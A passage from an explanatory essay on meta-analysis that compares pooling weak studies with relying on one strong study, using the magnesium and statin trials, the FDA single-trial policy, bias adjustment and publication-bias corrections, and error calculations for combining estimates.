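| MAGIC, 2002 | 6,213 | 15.3% | 15.2% |

The 1991 pool contained only 78 deaths, and the evidence for magnesium was a difference of 28 deaths between the groups. Flather, Farkouh and colleagues later suggested in *Strengths and limitations of meta-analysis* (1997) that pools with fewer than 200 outcome events may be useful only for summarising the data and generating hypotheses, even when the p-value is extremely low. Salim Yusuf worked on both the 1991 pool and the 1997 paper.

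Supporters of magnesium made a serious argument that ISIS-4 might have tested the drug too late. Patients in LIMIT-2 typically received magnesium about three hours after their symptoms began, while the typical patient entered ISIS-4 after eight hours and received any clot-dissolving drug before the magnesium. In animal experiments, magnesium protected the heart only if it was already present when blood flow returned. Cappelleri, Lau and colleagues accepted an explanation of this kind in *An evaluation of large studies and meta-analyses of smaller studies*, writing that ISIS-4 had given magnesium in a way that other data suggested would be ineffective. They added that its control patients had a significantly lower death rate.

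ISIS-4 found no benefit from magnesium in patients treated early or in those who never received a clot-dissolving drug. But a supporter of magnesium could still distrust these subgroup results, because the trial had not been designed around timing. MAGIC tested early treatment directly by giving magnesium to high-risk patients within six hours of their first symptoms, and the death rates with and without it were almost identical. The death rate among control patients was 15 percent, about twice that in ISIS-4, so low risk could not explain the lack of benefit.

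This is about as good a case for relying on the strong study as medicine offers. ISIS-4 was right, but a random-effects average would have given it only 17 percent of the weight, as in the analysis that Sutton and colleagues cite. Still, the timing argument was reasonable in 1995, and it took a second large trial to refute it.

### Statins before heart surgery

In a more recent reversal, a single trial contradicted a Cochrane review of statins, which lower cholesterol. Cochrane announced in September 2015 that taking statins before heart surgery reduced the odds of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Its review pooled 17 trials with 2,138 participants and found an odds ratio of 0.54, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.67. STICS, a randomized trial that appeared a little over six months later, had more cases of atrial fibrillation than all the earlier trials together. Its odds ratio was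 1.04, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.30, and patients on the statin had more acute kidney injury.

Flather and colleagues' threshold would not have flagged this pool, since the width of its interval implies more than 300 cases. Chance does not plausibly explain the disagreement either, because if both were unbiased estimates of one effect, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Averaging the old pool and STICS in a common-effect model would give them nearly equal weight and produce an odds ratio of about 0.75, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.88. This apparently solid evidence of a moderate benefit would come entirely from the small trials, which are the ones in doubt.

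Ian Roberts, an epidemiologist and an editor of a Cochrane group, had already argued that reviews of small trials waste research money. Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou disagreed, writing that funders and regulators could not be expected to back an expensive trial without "some reassurance from the results of smaller existing studies". Roberts (2016), in *Misleading meta-analyses of small trials?*, replied that pooled small trials provide no reassurance because their results are so often misleading. The STICS investigators had doubted the large benefit and designed their trial to detect a smaller, more plausible one. Roberts argued that a review done before a new trial should mainly establish whether anyone has already run a good, adequately powered trial.

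Roberts is right that the statin pool was a poor guide to the size of the effect, but Chalmers and Glasziou's argument doesn't require an accurate estimate. A funder with money for one large trial has to choose among many treatments, and small trials may improve on the choice an expert would make from theory alone. The streptokinase pool would have pointed a funder in the right direction. The damage in 2015 came from a press release that presented the statin pool as a finished answer and, according to Roberts, contained no caveats and no call for a larger trial.

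### One trial or two for a new drug

Drug regulators can demand the evidence they want before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected two convincing trials, each of which had to succeed on its own. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. That evidence can come from research on how the drug works, animal experiments, related drugs or patient records, among other sources.

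The change is smaller than it sounds. The law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials nonetheless objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

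Prasad and Makary themselves give the simple arithmetic behind requiring two trials. An inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in two. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. Regulators would approve 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones if they required one trial, compared with 81 effective drugs and probably at most one useless drug if they required two.

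Prasad and Makary answer that companies seldom test drugs with no biological promise, and that more trials give no protection if they all share a bad design, such as a poor comparison drug or a dubious outcome measure. Each pivotal trial may also cost $30 million to $150 million, and they expect reviewers to examine one trial more carefully than two. They would still ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the outcome is short-term or only a stand-in for what patients care about, or when the first trial has a flaw.

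Much therefore depends on the confirmatory evidence, which has to replace the second trial. Magnesium had a plausible mechanism and encouraging animal experiments, but it didn't save lives. It would have failed the new standard too, but only because ISIS-4 existed. If LIMIT-2 had been the only large trial, its statistically significant result and the supporting biology would have made a respectable application.

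### When the strong study is the one that misleads

LIMIT-2 was a randomized trial with more than 2,000 patients, and when it appeared in 1992 it was by far the best single study of magnesium. Someone who relied on it then would have wrongly concluded that magnesium reduces deaths. Its confidence interval ran from a 1 percent reduction in deaths to a 43 percent reduction, so chance alone could explain the error. Whether to trust the strongest study depends on how strong it is, but readers tend to judge that by comparing it with the other studies available.

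A large study can also be weaker than it looks. One trial of school meals in the nudge literature included many children but randomized only 12 schools. Schools that received both a professional chef and nudges finished with a figure for fruit 27 percentage points higher than schools that received neither. Simonsohn and colleagues noticed that the gap had been almost 22 points before the experiment began, so it grew by only about 5 points. The original researchers had adjusted for the initial gap, but the meta-analysts used the final figures without adjusting them.

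A strong study may also give an accurate result that doesn't apply to the patients a doctor is treating. *Criticisms of Meta-Analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2009) describes an invented stroke drug that researchers test first on very sick patients and then on progressively healthier ones. The risk ratio rises from 0.55 in the first trial to 0.82 in the fifth, with an average of 0.67. A large new trial in still healthier patients then gives 0.91, which was predictable from the trend even though it seems to refute the pooled average. A doctor who relied only on the new trial would undertreat the sickest patients. Borenstein and colleagues add that large trials contradict one another, so a trial that disagrees with a pooled result is not automatically the one to believe.

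A strong study can still mislead if it reached the reader because of its result. If a company runs four trials of an inert drug, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a single trial, and a reader who sees only the successful trial can't tell that the others were run. Registration helps because it shows that the other trials exist. Stories about pooling are selected in a similar way. People retell the magnesium and statin cases because a large trial overturned the pooled result, and two such cases can't establish how often that happens.

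## The case for discounting weak studies before combining them

An analyst can also keep every study but give less weight to the less trustworthy ones. Weak studies then still contribute to the estimate, but five of them can't outweigh a good one merely because their results agree. The hard part is choosing the size of the discount. In the six-study example, the methods below give estimates from −0.10 to 0.23 because they rest on different assumptions about why the weak studies are weak.

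### Partial pooling and the eight schools

Partial pooling estimates each study's own effect by pulling its result toward the group average, more strongly when the result is noisy:

θ̂ᵢ = Bᵢyᵢ + (1 − Bᵢ)M*

Bᵢ = τ² / (τ² + SEᵢ²)

M* is the random-effects mean, and Bᵢ is the weight given to a study's own result. Bᵢ is near 1 for a very precise study and near 0 for a very noisy one.

The statistician Donald Rubin published the standard example in 1981. Eight American high schools had each run an experiment on coaching for the verbal part of the SAT, a college admission test scored from 200 to 800. The last two columns show the formula's results for two values of tau.

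| School | Measured effect (points) | Standard error | Estimate if tau is 5 | Estimate if tau is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

School A's programme appears outstanding, but its standard error is so large that with a tau of 5 its result gets only a tenth of the weight. Its adjusted estimate is then the same as that of school G, whose effect was smaller but measured more precisely.

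The results depend heavily on tau, and the eight schools provide little information about it. Q is 4.7, below the 7 expected by chance, so the DerSimonian-Laird formula sets tau to zero and estimates every school's effect as the common mean of 7.7. That would mean coaching works equally well everywhere, which eight noisy experiments can't establish. Rubin instead averaged over many possible values of tau, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Analyses of this kind estimate school A's effect at roughly 10 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 30.

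Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across the group. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues proved in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) that this holds even when the measurements within each group are correlated. But if school A's programme really was exceptional, partial pooling underrates it.

In the six-study example, partial pooling moves the strong study's estimate from 0.10 to 0.14 and the highest weak estimate from 0.65 to 0.46. The 0.14 is an estimate for the strong study's own setting, and it is a good one only if the studies are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect one study's true effect to be higher than another's. If the true effect is 0.10 and all five weak studies overstate it by 0.30, the strong study was already right and pooling has made its estimate worse.

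One response is to sort the studies into types, such as randomized and observational, and give each type its own mean. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, point out that there are usually only a few types, so the analyst's prior assumptions largely determine the estimate of how much the types differ. The overall mean may not be useful either, since an average of animal experiments and human trials, for example, describes neither animals nor people.

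### Giving each study a prior for its bias

An analyst who suspects that a study is biased can estimate the bias and subtract it. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this when the size of the bias is uncertain.

The analyst first defines the target question, including the population, treatment, alternative and outcome. The analyst then writes a short protocol for an idealized version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws in execution. Differences between the real study and the idealized one are internal biases, such as poor blinding, while differences between the idealized study and the target question are external biases, such as a different dose.

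Assessors then judge the size of each bias. For an internal bias, they imagine that the treatment does nothing and ask how large an effect the flaw alone might produce. They give a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. Adding up the biases gives each study an expected bias mᵢ and a variance vᵢ that represents the assessors' uncertainty. For biases that don't depend on the size of the treatment effect, the adjustment is:

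adjusted estimate = yᵢ − mᵢ

weight = 1 / (SEᵢ² + vᵢ + τ²)

A large study with an uncertain bias therefore loses much of its advantage, since vᵢ does not shrink as the sample grows.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. A British appraisal had found 11 studies, most of them poor, and relied mainly on the two most relevant, which gave an odds ratio of 0.37. Turner and colleagues used eight studies, only one of them a randomized trial.

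| Analysis of the anti-D studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two most relevant studies | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| All eight, random-effects model | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| All eight, adjusted for bias | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The adjustment nearly tripled the variance, but the evidence still favoured the injection. The estimated effect grew slightly, because some differences, such as giving one dose instead of two, would have made the treatment look less effective than it is. The two studies behind the original appraisal received the heaviest discounts. For the larger of them, allowing for the first group of biases alone almost doubled the standard error.

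The four authors assessed the studies themselves, each spending about two hours per study. Their separate judgments gave odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31. This agreement is reassuring, but they discussed the papers together and could easily share a mistake.

A more serious problem is that Turner and colleagues treat the biases of different studies as independent. They acknowledge that biases are probably positively correlated across trials, and that their method therefore discounts the studies too little. In the six-study example, suppose an assessor expects each weak study to overstate the effect by 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the biases are independent, the combined estimate is 0.15, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.28. If all five weak studies share the same unknown bias, the estimate is 0.13, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.27, which includes zero.

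Data on past studies could replace the assessors' judgments. Villner and Bottai describe a method by Nicky Welton and colleagues that uses earlier meta-analyses to estimate the typical bias of flawed trials. It distinguishes bias that varies between trials from the average bias within a meta-analysis, so it does limit how much many flawed trials can add. But the analyst must assume that the new trials resemble the old ones.

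### Quality scores as weights

A quicker approach is to score each study's quality and multiply its weight by the score. David Spiegelhalter and Nicky Best gave randomized trials a score of 1, studies of patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2, according to Villner and Bottai. A score of 0.5 means the variance of a study's internal bias equals the ordinary variation between studies, and a score of 0.2 means it is four times that variation.

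Most quality scores have no such basis. They are sums of points for features such as blinding and clear reporting. In 2001 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and the statistician Keith O'Rourke objected that weighting by these scores generally leaves the pooled estimate biased. A low weight reduces a bad study's influence but does not correct its error. The total score also does not show which flaw a study has or whether that flaw would raise or lower its result. Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to model how each feature affects the results.

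The six-study example supports them. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and the weak studies overstate it by 0.30. If the common-effect model gives them a quality weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.14, which is fairly close to the true effect. But with fifty weak studies instead of five, the same discount gives 0.28.

Which studies count as good also depends on the scale used. The University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias* describes how Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 scales to the same set of trials on preventing blood clots. On some scales, the trials rated higher showed little benefit from the newer drug and those rated lower showed a clear benefit, while on others it was the reverse.

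### Keeping only the precise studies

Precision is easier to agree on than quality. Precision also matters when journals favour significant results, because a small study needs a large estimate to reach significance. *Could It Be Better to Discard 90% of the Data?* (Stanley, Jarrell and Doucouliagos, 2009) proposed averaging only the most precise tenth of the estimates.

The simulations used collections of 40 or 80 estimates in which some researchers reran their analysis with new data until they got a significant positive result. The table shows the average answers for 80 estimates with I squared at 58 percent, when half the researchers did this.

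| Method | True effect 0 | True effect 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-effects model | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| Common-effect model | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| Most precise tenth | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| Regression on the standard error | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Using only the most precise tenth of the studies gave nearly the right answer when the effect was real. It still gave an estimate of 0.30 when there was no effect, so it is a poor test of whether an effect exists. When there was no selective reporting, discarding 90 percent of the data led to more than four times the mean squared error of the random-effects model.

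Keeping only the most precise tenth of published estimates can change the conclusion. The average of 1,474 estimates implied that raising the minimum wage by 10 percent reduces employment by about 2 percent, but the most precise tenth implied a reduction of only 0.2 percent. The same rule lowered the estimated effect of a shared currency on trade from 136 percent to 10 percent. Stanley and colleagues warn against using the rule when there are few estimates. With six studies, it would keep only the strong one, so it would no longer be a compromise between pooling the studies and trusting one.

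A related method averages only the studies with enough statistical power. A study has 80 percent power to detect an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. According to *WAAPWLS (Weighted Average of Adequately Powered Studies) Method*, the documentation for one implementation, the analyst first averages all the studies, divides that average by 2.8, and keeps the studies whose standard errors are no larger than the result. If fewer than two studies qualify, the analyst uses the original average. Stanley, Doucouliagos and Ioannidis (2017), in *Finding the power to reduce publication bias*, found that this method was less biased than the random-effects model when researchers reported results selectively.

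In the six-study example, the common-effect mean is 0.23 and the standard-error cutoff is 0.083. Only the strong study qualifies, so the method falls back on the common-effect mean. The cutoff also depends on that mean, which may be too high. If the true effect is 0.10, a study needs a standard error of 0.036 or less to have enough power, and all six have standard errors well above that.

Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2015) examined 159 areas of economics in *The power of bias in economics research* and found a median statistical power of 18 percent or less. In half of those areas, nearly 90 percent of the results came from underpowered studies.

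### Correcting for results that never appeared

A selection model tries to reconstruct the results that are missing. It describes how likely a result is to be published, given its p-value, and estimates this together with the average effect and tau. The probability density of a published result is:

f(yᵢ) = w(yᵢ) × N(yᵢ; μ, τ² + SEᵢ²) / Aᵢ

N is the bell curve, w is the chance of publication, and Aᵢ is the average chance of publication for a study with that precision. In the simplest version, w takes one value for significant positive results and a lower one for all other results.

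Suppose the true effect is 0.10 in every study and a significant positive result is four times as likely as any other to be published. Published studies with a standard error of 0.20 would then average about 0.17. A selection model can recover the 0.10 if its assumptions are right. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) simulated 300 studies, of which 182 survived selection, and a model fitted to those 182 closely reproduced the distribution of all 300. But a selection model needs a reasonable number of insignificant results to estimate how many are missing, and the six-study example has only three, including the strong study. Selection of this strength would also explain only about a quarter of the gap between the weak studies' average of 0.40 and the strong study's 0.10.

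PET-PEESE uses the relationship between the estimates and their standard errors instead. Its first part, the precision-effect test (PET), fits a line through the studies, giving precise ones more weight:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁SEᵢ + error

The intercept β₀ is the predicted result of a study with no chance error. PET tends to underestimate real effects, as in the simulation where it gave 0.88 instead of 1. The second part, PEESE, therefore replaces the standard error with its square, which makes the correction smaller for precise studies. Analysts usually report the PEESE estimate if PET finds a significant effect and the PET estimate otherwise.

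For the six studies, PET gives −0.10 and PEESE gives 0.04. The PET estimate isn't significant, so the procedure uses −0.10, which is lower than any of the six estimates. Both methods extrapolate beyond the most precise study and treat the link between study size and effect as bias. If the small trials enrolled sicker patients who benefited more, the correction would remove a true difference.

Selection models and PET-PEESE can give considerably different estimates on real data. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the uncorrected average was −0.14 standard deviations, and the selection model's estimate was much closer to it than the PEESE estimate was.

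Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) averages over many models instead of choosing one. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes a version with 36 models. Each combines one of two assumptions about the average effect (zero or not), one of two about heterogeneity (present or absent) and one of nine about publication bias (no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE). Models that predict the data better get more weight. In experiments on precognition (sensing future events), unadjusted methods found overwhelming evidence of an effect, but almost no evidence remained after RoBMA's correction.

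The average can still be wrong if none of the 36 models describes how results were selected. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) simulated selection that depended smoothly on effect size instead of jumping at significance thresholds. In those simulations, an estimator that added information from outside the published trials did substantially better than a simplified version of RoBMA. The comparison comes from that estimator's developers, but outside information would plausibly help when published results alone can't show what is missing.

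### How well the corrections work

Evan Carter, Felix Schönbrodt, Will Gervais and Joseph Hilgard compared the main methods in 2019 by simulating 432 kinds of psychological literature. They varied the true effect, heterogeneity, number of studies, publication bias and use of questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses until one is significant (p-hacking). No method was reliable under all conditions. Carter and colleagues advised analysts to report results from several methods and consider when each fails.

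According to R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, a post by one of the four, the ordinary random-effects model had a false positive rate approaching 100 percent when there was publication bias. So did trim-and-fill, an older correction that adds imaginary studies to make the results symmetrical. Without publication bias, the random-effects model performed better than all the corrections, even when there were some questionable research practices. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reports further simulations in which p-hacking made the estimates from all the methods 0.1 to 0.2 too low.

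P-hacking can also partly offset publication bias. If researchers turn small, insignificant results into barely significant ones, more small estimates get published and the average falls. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) modelled both processes in the nudge data that Data Colada criticised. It estimated that the true average effect was 0.17, and that the published average would have been 0.96 with publication bias alone but was 0.53 with p-hacking as well. In research on foreign aid and growth, p-hacking seemed to make the bias worse. Maier and colleagues had put the average nudge effect near zero, so two careful corrections of the same literature disagree about whether nudges have any effect on average.

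People who invent a method often choose the simulations that test it, which makes it easy to favour the new method. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) proposes shared tests developed separately from the methods, and builds one for publication bias from four earlier sets of simulations. On average, the common-effect model estimated effects more accurately than the random-effects model, because it gave less weight to small studies. For every method except RoBMA, a significant result was almost as likely when there was no effect as when there was one. Bartoš helped create RoBMA, but other researchers had designed the simulations. Non-significant results were more informative, so an analysis corrected for publication bias deserves more trust when it finds no significant effect than when it finds one.

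Almost all of these methods assume that the reported standard errors are right. In a randomized trial, standard errors depend largely on the number of participants, but in observational research they also depend on the analyst's choices. Treating pupils in the same class as unrelated, for example, can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) found that such false precision undermines both inverse-variance weights and corrections such as PET-PEESE, and that selection models do not fix the problem. An unweighted average sometimes did better than the widely used corrections.

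Suppose the weak study with the estimate of 0.65 had wrongly reported a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.20. It would get 61 percent of the weight in a common-effect analysis, and the pooled estimate would rise from 0.23 to 0.47. The unweighted average would stay at 0.35. Irsova and colleagues offer a correction called MAIVE, which replaces each study's reported precision with the precision predicted from its sample size. A study with 100 participants then can't gain influence by reporting an implausibly small standard error. *Spurious Precision in Meta-Analysis*, their own account of the work, says that MAIVE is not a cure-all.

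### Discounting one study of deworming

None of these statistical corrections could help the charity evaluator GiveWell, because it had only one main study of the outcome it cared about. Beginning in 1998, a project in Kenya treated children in 75 schools for intestinal worms, with some schools starting earlier than others. About 20 years later, people who had received two to three extra years of treatment as children were spending 14 percent more than the comparison group.

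This would be a remarkable return on pills that cost around a dollar per child per year. But many other trials have measured shorter-term outcomes, such as weight and school performance, and found little effect on average. It is hard to see how a treatment that barely changed children's health could raise their adult living standards so much.

In the model it used in 2022, GiveWell multiplied the long-run benefit by 0.13, which it called a replicability adjustment. This reduces the 14 percent gain to about 1.8 percent. The treatment is so cheap that even a gain that small could make it good value.

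The discount works like partial pooling toward zero. If the study's standard error were 7 percentage points, a multiplier of 0.13 would match a prior belief that long-run effects typically lie within about 2.7 points of zero. An analyst with that belief would give the Kenyan result some weight but expect most of it to be error.

The main objection is that the 0.13 multiplier depends on judgment, and the estimated benefit is proportional to it. Using 0.05 instead would cut the benefit by more than 60 percent, and one long-run study can't settle which value is right. But using the full 14 percent or ignoring the study would also be a judgment, since these amount to multipliers of 1 and 0. GiveWell at least states its number, so a donor who disagrees can change it and recalculate.

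Discounting the size of an effect also does not correct other assumptions. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in 2022 that GiveWell had assumed the income gains from deworming would stay constant for decades, although they appeared to shrink between follow-ups of the Kenyan participants. GiveWell accepted that this might lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30 percent.

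## When a pool beats a single study

Whether to pool several weak studies or trust one strong one depends largely on how much true effects vary between settings and how far the weak studies err in the same direction. A short calculation shows how large each must be to change the choice.

### Comparing the expected errors

Suppose the analyst wants to know the average effect across settings. If the strong study's chance error is independent of how far its own setting differs from the average, the two variances add up:

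strong study's expected squared error = τ² + s²

Here s is the strong study's standard error. The expected squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions. Its square root, the typical error, is on the same scale as the effects.

Each weak study has the same two kinds of error, but averaging k of them divides the variance by k. It does nothing to a bias b that they all share, for example because journals favoured high results:

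weak pool's expected squared error = b² + (τ² + v) / k

v is the sampling variance of each weak study. The pool is therefore more accurate than the strong study when

b² < τ²(1 − 1/k) + s² − v/k

In the six-study example, s² is 0.0064, v is 0.04 and k is 5. If tau is zero, the strong study has an expected squared error of 0.0064 and the pool has 0.008 + b². The strong study has the smaller error whatever the bias is, because it is slightly more precise than the five weak studies combined and there are no differences between settings for pooling to average out.

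If tau is 0.175, the strong study's expected squared error rises to 0.037, nearly all of it because its setting may be unusual. The pool's is 0.014 + b², where b is the shared bias, so the pool now has the lower expected error as long as b is below about 0.15. The strong study's typical error is 0.19, while the pool's is 0.12 with no bias and 0.32 with a bias of 0.30.

More data of the same kind would do little to change this. Even an unlimited number of weak studies would do worse than the strong one if their shared bias exceeded 0.19. If the strong study had enough participants to bring its standard error to zero, it would still do worse than the five weak ones when their shared bias was below 0.13.

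The calculation assumes that the strong study is unbiased. If it is biased, its expected error must also include the square of that bias. The calculation also assumes that all six settings are random draws from the same distribution, and that the weak studies are equally precise and equally biased. If their biases vary around b, the variation adds to the pool's error, but averaging reduces it as it reduces chance error.

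The harder problem is finding values for tau and b. The tau estimate of 0.175 came from a formula that assumes no shared bias. With that tau and no bias, the strong study and the weak pool would typically differ by about 0.23, so the observed gap of 0.30 is unremarkable. But a shared overstatement of 0.30 with tau at zero would also fit the six results, so we can't tell from them whether the pool is much better or much worse than the strong study.

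### Whose effect the analyst wants to know

The comparison changes if the analyst wants the effect in the strong study's own setting. The strong study then has only its chance error, and its expected squared error is s², or 0.0064. The weak pool has to estimate a place where none of its studies happened, so it takes on an extra τ²:

b² + (τ² + v) / k + τ²

With tau at 0.175 and no bias, this comes to 0.045. The typical error is 0.08 for the strong study and 0.21 for the pool, and any bias makes the pool worse. If a hospital has run a large trial on its own patients and wants to know whether the treatment works there, it has little reason to prefer five small trials from elsewhere.

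Someone may instead plan to use the treatment in a new place. If nothing is known about how that place differs from the others, the extra τ² applies to both methods, so the pool is still more accurate when the shared bias is below 0.15. Its advantage is smaller, though, with a typical error of 0.21 against 0.26. If the new place closely resembles the strong study's setting, the strong study is again the better guide.

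Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for social science in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*. A study can support a conclusion about the particular population, design and analysis it used, or about the average across all the populations, designs and analyses that researchers might reasonably have used. Suppose 30 percent of tested hypotheses are true and a study has 90 percent power. If effects don't vary, a significant result makes the hypothesis 88.5 percent likely to be true. If effects vary enough to double the study's standard error as an estimate of the average, the probability that the hypothesis is true on average falls to 49.2 percent.

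Holzmeister and colleagues see no obvious reason for researchers to care more about one design and analysis than about all the equally defensible ones. This is persuasive for a psychologist testing a theory about, say, competition and moral behaviour, since the theory is not about one questionnaire, but less so for a health service that plans to copy a trial's protocol exactly. They agree that whether to care more about one population than others depends on whom the researcher wants to learn about.

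*The unappreciated heterogeneity of effect sizes* (2019) calls the preference for single definitive large studies "misguided" when effects vary and researchers want to generalize to a population of studies. A reader can keep the preference if they don't want to generalize or if they know that effects vary little (tau is close to zero).

### Using both

So far the strong study has competed against the weak ones, but nobody has to choose. An analyst can give the weak pool a weight λ and the strong study the rest. When the two estimates are independent, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

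λ = A / (A + P + b²)

where A is the strong study's expected squared error and P is the weak pool's without its bias. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give a general version that also covers estimates with correlated errors.

With this weight, the combined estimate is more accurate than either source alone, because the two sources' chance errors are independent even if one source is biased. The table shows the typical errors for the average effect when tau is 0.175.

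| Shared bias | Best weight on weak studies | Strong study alone | Weak studies alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 26% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Combining the two sources reduces error most, in relative terms, when they are equally good, which is also when people are most likely to argue about which to trust. At a bias of 0.15, either source alone has a typical error of 0.19, and weighting them equally reduces it to 0.14.

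The formula depends only on the size of the bias. An analyst who also knows its direction should subtract the bias first, as Turner and colleagues do with their assessors' estimates, and then use b² for the remaining uncertainty. If the target is the strong study's own setting, the best weight on the weak studies is only about 13 percent, even when they have no bias. That gives an estimate of 0.14, the same as partial pooling.

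A rough estimate of b may be enough. Even if the analyst ignores bias and uses the ordinary random-effects mean of all six studies, the result is more accurate than the strong study alone when the true bias is below about 0.23. If tau is zero, the common-effect mean of all six is more accurate than the strong study when the bias is below 0.12, even though the weak studies alone are less accurate than the strong study at any bias. In both cases the limit is √(A + P), the typical gap between the two sources if neither were biased.

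### When nobody knows the bias

The gap between the weak pool and the strong study is an obvious estimate of b. Oberst and colleagues study an estimator that replaces b² with the square of this gap. In the six-study example, the gap is 0.30. If tau is 0.175, the weak studies get 26 percent of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.18. If tau is zero, they get 6 percent and the combined estimate is 0.12.

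This is a sensible compromise, but it can't guarantee an improvement. The gap between the two sources includes the chance errors of both, so when they are independent it is at least as noisy as the strong study. Oberst and colleagues point to a classical result in statistics that any method of combining the two that beats the unbiased estimate when the bias is small must do worse than it at some other level of bias.

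In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, when the two sources were equally precise, the combined estimate was better than the unbiased one as long as the bias was less than about two standard errors. For most of the methods they compared, combining did the most harm when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to matter but still hard to distinguish from chance. Much larger biases did little harm because the gap between the sources was obvious and the estimator gave almost no weight to the biased one. They advise against combining when the bias is likely to be substantial.

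Confidence intervals are subject to a stricter limit. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes a 2021 result on combining a randomized trial with observational data. Without prior information that the bias is small, an interval that is valid for any bias can't be shorter than the trial's own interval by more than a constant factor, however much observational data is added. Pooling is easier to defend when there are many studies and their biases average out to zero, but that assumes they have no shared bias.

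Estimating a separate bias for each weak study can give too much weight to one that matches the strong study by chance. In the example, the weak study with an estimate of 0.10 matches the strong one exactly, so it would appear unbiased and get far more weight than the others. But with a standard error of 0.20, it could easily have matched by luck. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) finds that separate bias estimates can overfit noisy data in this way when researchers use a small pilot sample to decide how much weight to give past experiments. Using one bias estimate for the whole group can do substantially better, though not in every setting. Each past experiment's share of the group's weight then depends only on its precision, not on whether it happens to agree with the pilot.

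An analyst can also leave b unknown and calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than estimate it from six studies. *Introducing the b-value* (2026) treats combining biased and unbiased estimates as this kind of sensitivity analysis. For the six studies, the random-effects interval runs from 0.12 to 0.52, and the weak studies have 72 percent of the weight. If tau stays at 0.175, correcting for a shared overstatement of about 0.16 in the weak studies would lower the bottom of the interval to zero. An analyst who thinks the weak studies could easily be that far off should not report that the average effect is positive.

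### How much effects vary in practice

The best evidence on tau comes from replications in which many laboratories run one preregistered experiment with the same protocol. These projects publish every laboratory's result, so publication selection can't distort the variation between laboratories. *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) covers 68 meta-analyses from 13 such projects in social and cognitive psychology. In 48 of them, the differences between laboratories were not statistically significant. For effects measured as standardized mean differences, the median tau was 0.09, and a quarter of the estimates were below 0.001.

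Some effects did vary a great deal. The largest tau was 0.69, for an experiment in which people guessed the height of Mount Everest after seeing a high or low number. A similar experiment asked about the population of Chicago, which people who live nearby are more likely to know. Larger average effects generally varied more, and the correlation between effect size and tau was 0.77. Among the 22 standardized effects whose averages did not differ significantly from zero, the average tau was only 0.018. If a treatment does nothing on average in studies this similar, it probably does nothing anywhere, and the strong study's setting matters little.

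Olsson-Collentine and colleagues had a mean power of only 43 percent to detect small heterogeneity, so they could have missed it in many of their nonsignificant results. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) interprets this kind of evidence differently, arguing that heterogeneity is far from trivial if it persists when laboratories use identical materials in a deliberate attempt to eliminate it. Both interpretations are compatible with a tau of around 0.09, which is small compared with the standard error of a typical weak study but slightly larger than the strong study's standard error of 0.08.

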